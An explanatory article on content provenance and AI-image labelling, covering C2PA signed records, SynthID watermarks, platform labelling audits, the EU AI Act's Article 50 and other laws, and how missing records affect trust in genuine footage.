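A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how people edited it. The main standard is Content Credentials, which six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard.

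Suppose Hana photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a record of its model and the time. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data, which would change if anyone altered a single pixel. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. The manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate, so anyone can check that a genuine camera of that make signed the file and that the file has not changed since.

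The signature proves nothing about the scene. The camera would have signed the file the same way if Hana had photographed a street that a film crew had flooded, or a screen showing an AI image.

Hana sends the picture to a newspaper, where an editor crops and brightens it. This changes the image data, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the editing software supports the standard, it writes and signs a new record that lists the changes and includes the camera's record. A reader can then trace the picture back to the camera. If the software doesn't support the standard, the edited picture has no valid record linking it to the camera.

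Adobe's Photoshop automatically attaches editing records called Content Credentials, which have caused trouble for some photographers. They complained that Meta was putting a "Made by AI" tag on photographs they had only edited. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info", The Verge reported.

When the newspaper publishes the picture, it can sign the file too. This signature may be the most useful to readers, because they know the newspaper and can complain to it. But the signature shows only that the newspaper published the file, so the caption could still name the wrong town.

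A reader then saves the picture and reposts it with the words "Houston, right now". Platforms usually compress an upload into a new file, and Wu and colleagues note that this can remove the record, as can converting the file or taking a screenshot. Hana's photograph now has a false caption and no record, so people who see the repost cannot trace it to her camera.

### An AI image with a watermark

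When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a badger on a trampoline, OpenAI attaches a C2PA record to the image and adds SynthID, Google's watermark. The watermark is a pattern of changes to the image that are too slight to see but that matching software can detect.

The C2PA record can hold details such as the name of the tool, while the watermark shows little more than that a participating company's model made or altered the image. But the watermark is harder to lose. If a platform discards the record when Emil posts the badger picture, the watermark may remain, and it can often survive a screenshot.

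Anyone who doubts the badger can upload the picture to OpenAI's checking page, which searches for both signals. If the page finds one, that is strong evidence that OpenAI's tools processed the file. A negative result doesn't show that the badger is real, because a generator the page doesn't cover could have made the picture, or the signals could have been lost. Wu and colleagues also cite research from August 2026 showing that an attacker can remove watermarks.

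Detecting a mark can quickly settle an argument over whether an image is AI-generated. In July 2026 Google's detector helped to debunk a fake photograph of an American senator in hospital. But each company's checker mainly recognises its own marks. In a small test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Google's chatbot Gemini recognised all five images from Google's own generator, even without their visible watermarks, but did much worse with videos from OpenAI's Sora.

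A watermark doesn't show that a picture is misleading, either. If the newspaper had used an AI model to extend the sky in Hana's photograph, the file could carry the same watermark as Emil's badger, though the flood was real.

### What platforms keep and show

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. None of them kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube told viewers that the video might not be real, with a notice in a description they had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. A test with one video can't show how reliably any platform keeps or shows these records.

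In a larger audit that autumn, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

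Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or one in seven, and was the only platform that had not improved. By the rough estimate given earlier, labelling only one in six fakes might raise overall belief in fakes by making the unlabelled ones seem real, and Instagram's rate is slightly below that.

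Even these rates probably overstate how well the platforms do, because Indicator chose tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, while many people use generators that add no mark.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) sets technical standards for news organisations. Its *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* attributes the March results partly to platforms reading different data. Meta's generator writes "made by AI" in a standard photo metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both put the information in a C2PA record, yet Pinterest picked up only OpenAI's version. An AI image may therefore lack a label only because the generator and the platform use different fields.

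YouTube and Meta have changed their rules since Indicator's March audit, so its figures may understate what the two platforms do now. In May 2026 YouTube made its notices more prominent and began automatically labelling undeclared synthetic videos that it detects. Meta's rule on unlabelled images followed in December.

### Who has adopted the systems

C2PA has hundreds of members, including the camera makers Sony and Nikon, the Associated Press, Google and Meta. Members don't have to use the standard in every product. Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

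AI companies have moved fastest. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. OpenAI adopted SynthID that month, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs and Kakao as partners. When The Washington Post ran its test, the public could not use the detectors for Google's or OpenAI's watermarks. Now people can check an image in Gemini or on OpenAI's page, and Google is adding checks to its search engine and the Chrome browser.

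Signed photographs are much rarer. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to add C2PA records to photographs without a separate app, according to daily.dev's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. The phone adds them to every picture taken with its own camera app, and Google is extending the records to video on phones from the Pixel 8 onwards, as 9to5Google reported. Meta plans to label pictures that a camera captured. If it does, Hana's photograph could keep some sign of its origin after a repost.

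### Whether people notice and understand the records

Provenance records can't inform people who never see them. The Verge's reporter had never come across a label while browsing TikTok or YouTube, even on plainly AI-generated videos. By May 2026, people had used Gemini's SynthID check only 50 million times, or once for every 2,000 of the 100 billion images and videos Google had marked. Many of those files were probably never posted anywhere, so the ratio understates how often people check the pictures they come across, but it still suggests that checking is rare.

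In an experiment published in 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to test how people respond when they do see provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one. But incomplete or invalid records led some people to disbelieve honest pictures. Participants also confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture.

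This confusion matters because provenance records often break. If an editor crops Hana's photograph in an old program and the platform then displays "invalid record", readers may conclude that the flood was fake.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark the output so that software can detect it as synthetic. It also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally, whom the Act calls deployers, to tell viewers when an image is a deepfake. A hidden watermark does not meet this second requirement, because viewers can't see it.

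Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave suppliers of AI systems already on the market four more months to add the marks. That extension ended on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so both rules now apply in full. The regulation also postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but those rules don't cover marking pictures. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

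A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 sets out how to comply. The code asks AI companies to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method is reliable enough (IPTC, 2026). It also asks them to preserve marks on pictures that people feed into their systems and to offer a free way to check for their own marks. By 2 February 2027, the companies should make their detection systems work together so people don't have to try each company's checker in turn.

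By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission (2026). Its list did not include Midjourney, the program that produced the picture of the pope's coat, or xAI, which makes Grok. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

The biggest gap is that the AI Act does not require platforms to preserve marks, although the European Commission strongly encourages them to. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. OpenAI must mark Emil's badger, but the Act does not stop the site where he posts it from discarding the C2PA record. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on platforms, may add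 duties.

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover platforms as well as AI services. They require both visible labels and hidden marks. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden marks and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. People who post AI content must declare it.

Labelling a post as AI-generated doesn't protect someone who spreads a false alarm. Chinese police detained a person who published an invented video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the post was labelled. Wu and colleagues cite the case to show that how a picture was made and whether its claim is true are separate questions.

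California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in the images their systems generate and to offer a free detection tool. A second law, Assembly Bill 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, will require large platforms to make any data showing that AI generated or altered a post "conspicuously available", as quoted in The Washington Post. As passed, the bill applies to platforms from January 2027. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must also let users embed origin data in what they record, which gives them a way to sign authentic images. Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among other places with label rules in force or on the way.

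### Real pictures without a record

Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at the Open University, told The Washington Post about a potential dystopia in which people have to mistrust all video and photography until someone proves it real. Bystanders would suffer most, because someone who films a police beating on an old phone, or sends the clip through an app that strips its provenance record, would have no record to show that the footage is real.

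How suspicious an unsigned picture should look depends on how many real pictures have records. Let f be the share of pictures that are synthetic, m the share of synthetic pictures with a mark that software can still detect, and s the share of real ones with an intact record. The chance that a picture with neither is synthetic is

P(synthetic | no signal) = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)(1 − s)]

Suppose that one picture in ten is synthetic.

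| Real pictures with an intact record | Synthetic pictures with a detectable mark | Chance that a picture with neither is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10% |
| 90% | None | 53% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 18% |

As long as few real pictures have provenance records, a missing record means almost nothing. If 90% of real pictures had them and nobody marked AI images, a picture without a record would be more likely to be synthetic than real, and viewers would have good reason to doubt the bystander's genuine footage. The objection therefore becomes stronger as records become more common.

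The table shows that the smaller the group without records, the more suspicious its pictures look. If phones eventually sign everything, hardly anyone will be left out, but the pictures those people take will look more suspicious than they would now. The people left out would probably include many who cannot afford a new phone.

Marking synthetic images works better, because each marked fake leaves one fewer among the unmarked pictures. In the table, marking 80% of the fakes lowers the chance that an unsigned picture is synthetic from 53% to 18%. But the remaining fakes become more believable, so a forger whose generator adds no mark would benefit from everyone else's compliance.

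Another reply is that a record is only one kind of evidence, since several people's unsigned videos of the same flood can support one another. This doesn't help the tenant with the leaking ceiling, who has only her own recording. Signing would help people in her position whose phones support it, because they could show that nobody had altered a video since they recorded it, but it would harm those whose phones don't, because a landlord could use the missing record as another reason to call the video fake.

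For now, a missing provenance record on social media means little, because platforms often strip them. The risk is more immediate with insurers, courts and newsrooms, which can ask for the original file and could come to expect a record in it.

### Whether the marks reach jokes

Under the AI Act, content counts as a deepfake if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, including an animal, and would falsely appear real, whether or not its maker meant to deceive anyone. The European Commission's guidelines exclude pictures of an elephant driving a car, a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese. The crab Jesus on Facebook would presumably be exempt too, but the rabbits on the trampoline and the synthetic kitchen would probably count as deepfakes.

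Under the guidelines, deployers should also consider whether a picture might easily mislead children, older people or others in its likely audience. ACT's *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026), an industry response to the draft, objected that this test would force labels onto clearly fictitious content. The final version exempts unrealistic scenes but keeps the test.

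However, most people who make AI images as jokes don't have to label them. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the guidelines apply this exemption to private individuals who post deepfakes on social media. An earlier draft of the guidelines applied the exemption more narrowly, according to Conventus Law. Pablo Xavier, who made the image of the pope's coat for fun, would not have to label it. Leonardo Alpuche wouldn't either, because he only reposted the image and so didn't use an AI system.

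Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional, even if they are outside the EU, as long as they post for an audience there. That would cover many of the Facebook pages and YouTube channels that rely on AI content, and the account that posted the rabbits if it earned a regular income. Regulators may struggle to find the owners of anonymous pages.

Professional satirists can disclose their use of AI without spoiling the joke, but only if viewers can clearly see that the work is satire. A comedian who posted the image of the pope in a coat, as it appeared on Twitter, would probably need an ordinary label, because so many people took it for a photograph.

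More joke images must carry the hidden mark than the visible label. An AI company must mark its images even when the customer is making a family Christmas card, so the company whose generator Xavier used would have to mark his image of the pope's coat today. Free models that people download and run themselves are a weak point, because the guidelines apply to open-source AI systems but not to components that aren't complete systems, such as a model on its own.

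A hidden watermark helps an ordinary viewer only if someone else checks for it. If Dora's platform had detected one in the picture of the pope's coat and shown a label, she could have learned that the picture was AI-generated without suspecting anything. She did not doubt the picture, so she had no reason to upload it to a checking page herself.
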